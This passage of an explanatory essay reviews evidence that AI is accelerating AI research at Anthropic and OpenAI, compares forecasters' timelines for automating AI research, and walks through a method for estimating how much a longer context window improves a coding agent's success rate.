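The doubling comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other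 companies' are.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which bears directly on the choice between the two formulas. But outsiders can't check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

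OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) breaks the work down by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents finished a research task without human help.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates suggest that on OpenAI's everyday research, an agent had at least an even chance of success only on tasks shorter than about three hours. METR's 12-hour figure for a model from February was for tidier tasks with clear instructions. Success also varied by type of work, with OpenAI's agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. A single time horizon or measure of speed would not show that difference.

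OpenAI reported that its agents' running time had grown to 3.1 times its researchers' working time, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that more agent time doesn't necessarily mean more research. The number of experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but so had the computing power available to run them. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue.

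Several tests suggest that judgement now limits models more than memory or speed does. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

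None of these tests varied the models' speed or context length, so they can't rule out some benefit from increasing either. But if a model designs a useless evaluation in ten minutes, faster inference alone wouldn't enable it to design a good one.

### What changed the forecasts?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. They estimate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figure of 1.9 falls to roughly the same number if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

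The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. One of their methods extrapolates the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, and gives the second half of 2027. Another extrapolates from researchers' reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. A third uses the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated and gives late 2027. None of the methods in their summary extrapolates context length or tokens per second.

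The group was already relying less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long a horizon a model needs before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had lowered one such requirement from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months.

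Ege Erdil, who also modelled inference speed on Nvidia's chips, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He has argued for years that research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, so adding AI labour without more experiments brings diminishing returns.

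The AI Futures Project and Erdil can therefore agree about how large context windows are and how fast models run, and still make forecasts that differ by more than a decade. They disagree partly about the two formulas for research, and partly about whether success on well-specified tasks will carry over to the rest of the economy. Better data on human memory and reaction times wouldn't help settle either question.

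### How to make the forecast

A forecaster should begin by naming a specific task. "Reasoning" is too broad, because a change that helps an agent search a large program may do nothing for a short maths problem. Suppose a company's programming agent completes 100 of 200 tasks that each take an engineer a week, and the company wants to know whether doubling the agent's context window will help with such tasks.

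The next step is to find out why the agent fails. Perhaps it ran out of room in its context window and lost track of what it had tried in 15 of the 100 failures, ran out of time in 25, and had all the information it needed but made a bad decision in 60. If a longer window fixed all 15 of those failures and caused no new ones, the success rate would rise from 50% to 57.5%. The company shouldn't expect more than that without evidence that a longer window also helps with the other failures.

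The company can then measure the gain by running all 200 tasks several times with each window. Repeating the runs matters because results vary by chance, and the tasks that the agent already completes should be included because a longer input can make a model less accurate. If the agent completes 106 tasks on average with the longer window, the elasticity of its success rate is ln(106 ÷ 100) ÷ ln 2, or 0.08. The same method works for speed, where the company would look for gains among the 25 tasks that failed for lack of time.

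The company shouldn't use that 0.08 for another doubling without rechecking the failures. Once the agent has enough room for a week's work, the next doubling may add nothing. If the company gives it tasks that last a month, lack of room could become the main problem.

This forecast should give little weight to human correlations. Even the 0.72 correlation between working memory and reasoning describes how people differ, so it can't replace a test of what happens when one agent gets a larger window. Psychology is more useful for sorting the 60 bad decisions. In some, the agent may have kept returning to a rejected idea, as a person might. For those, the company might gain more by training the agent to drop old guesses than by giving it room to keep more of them.
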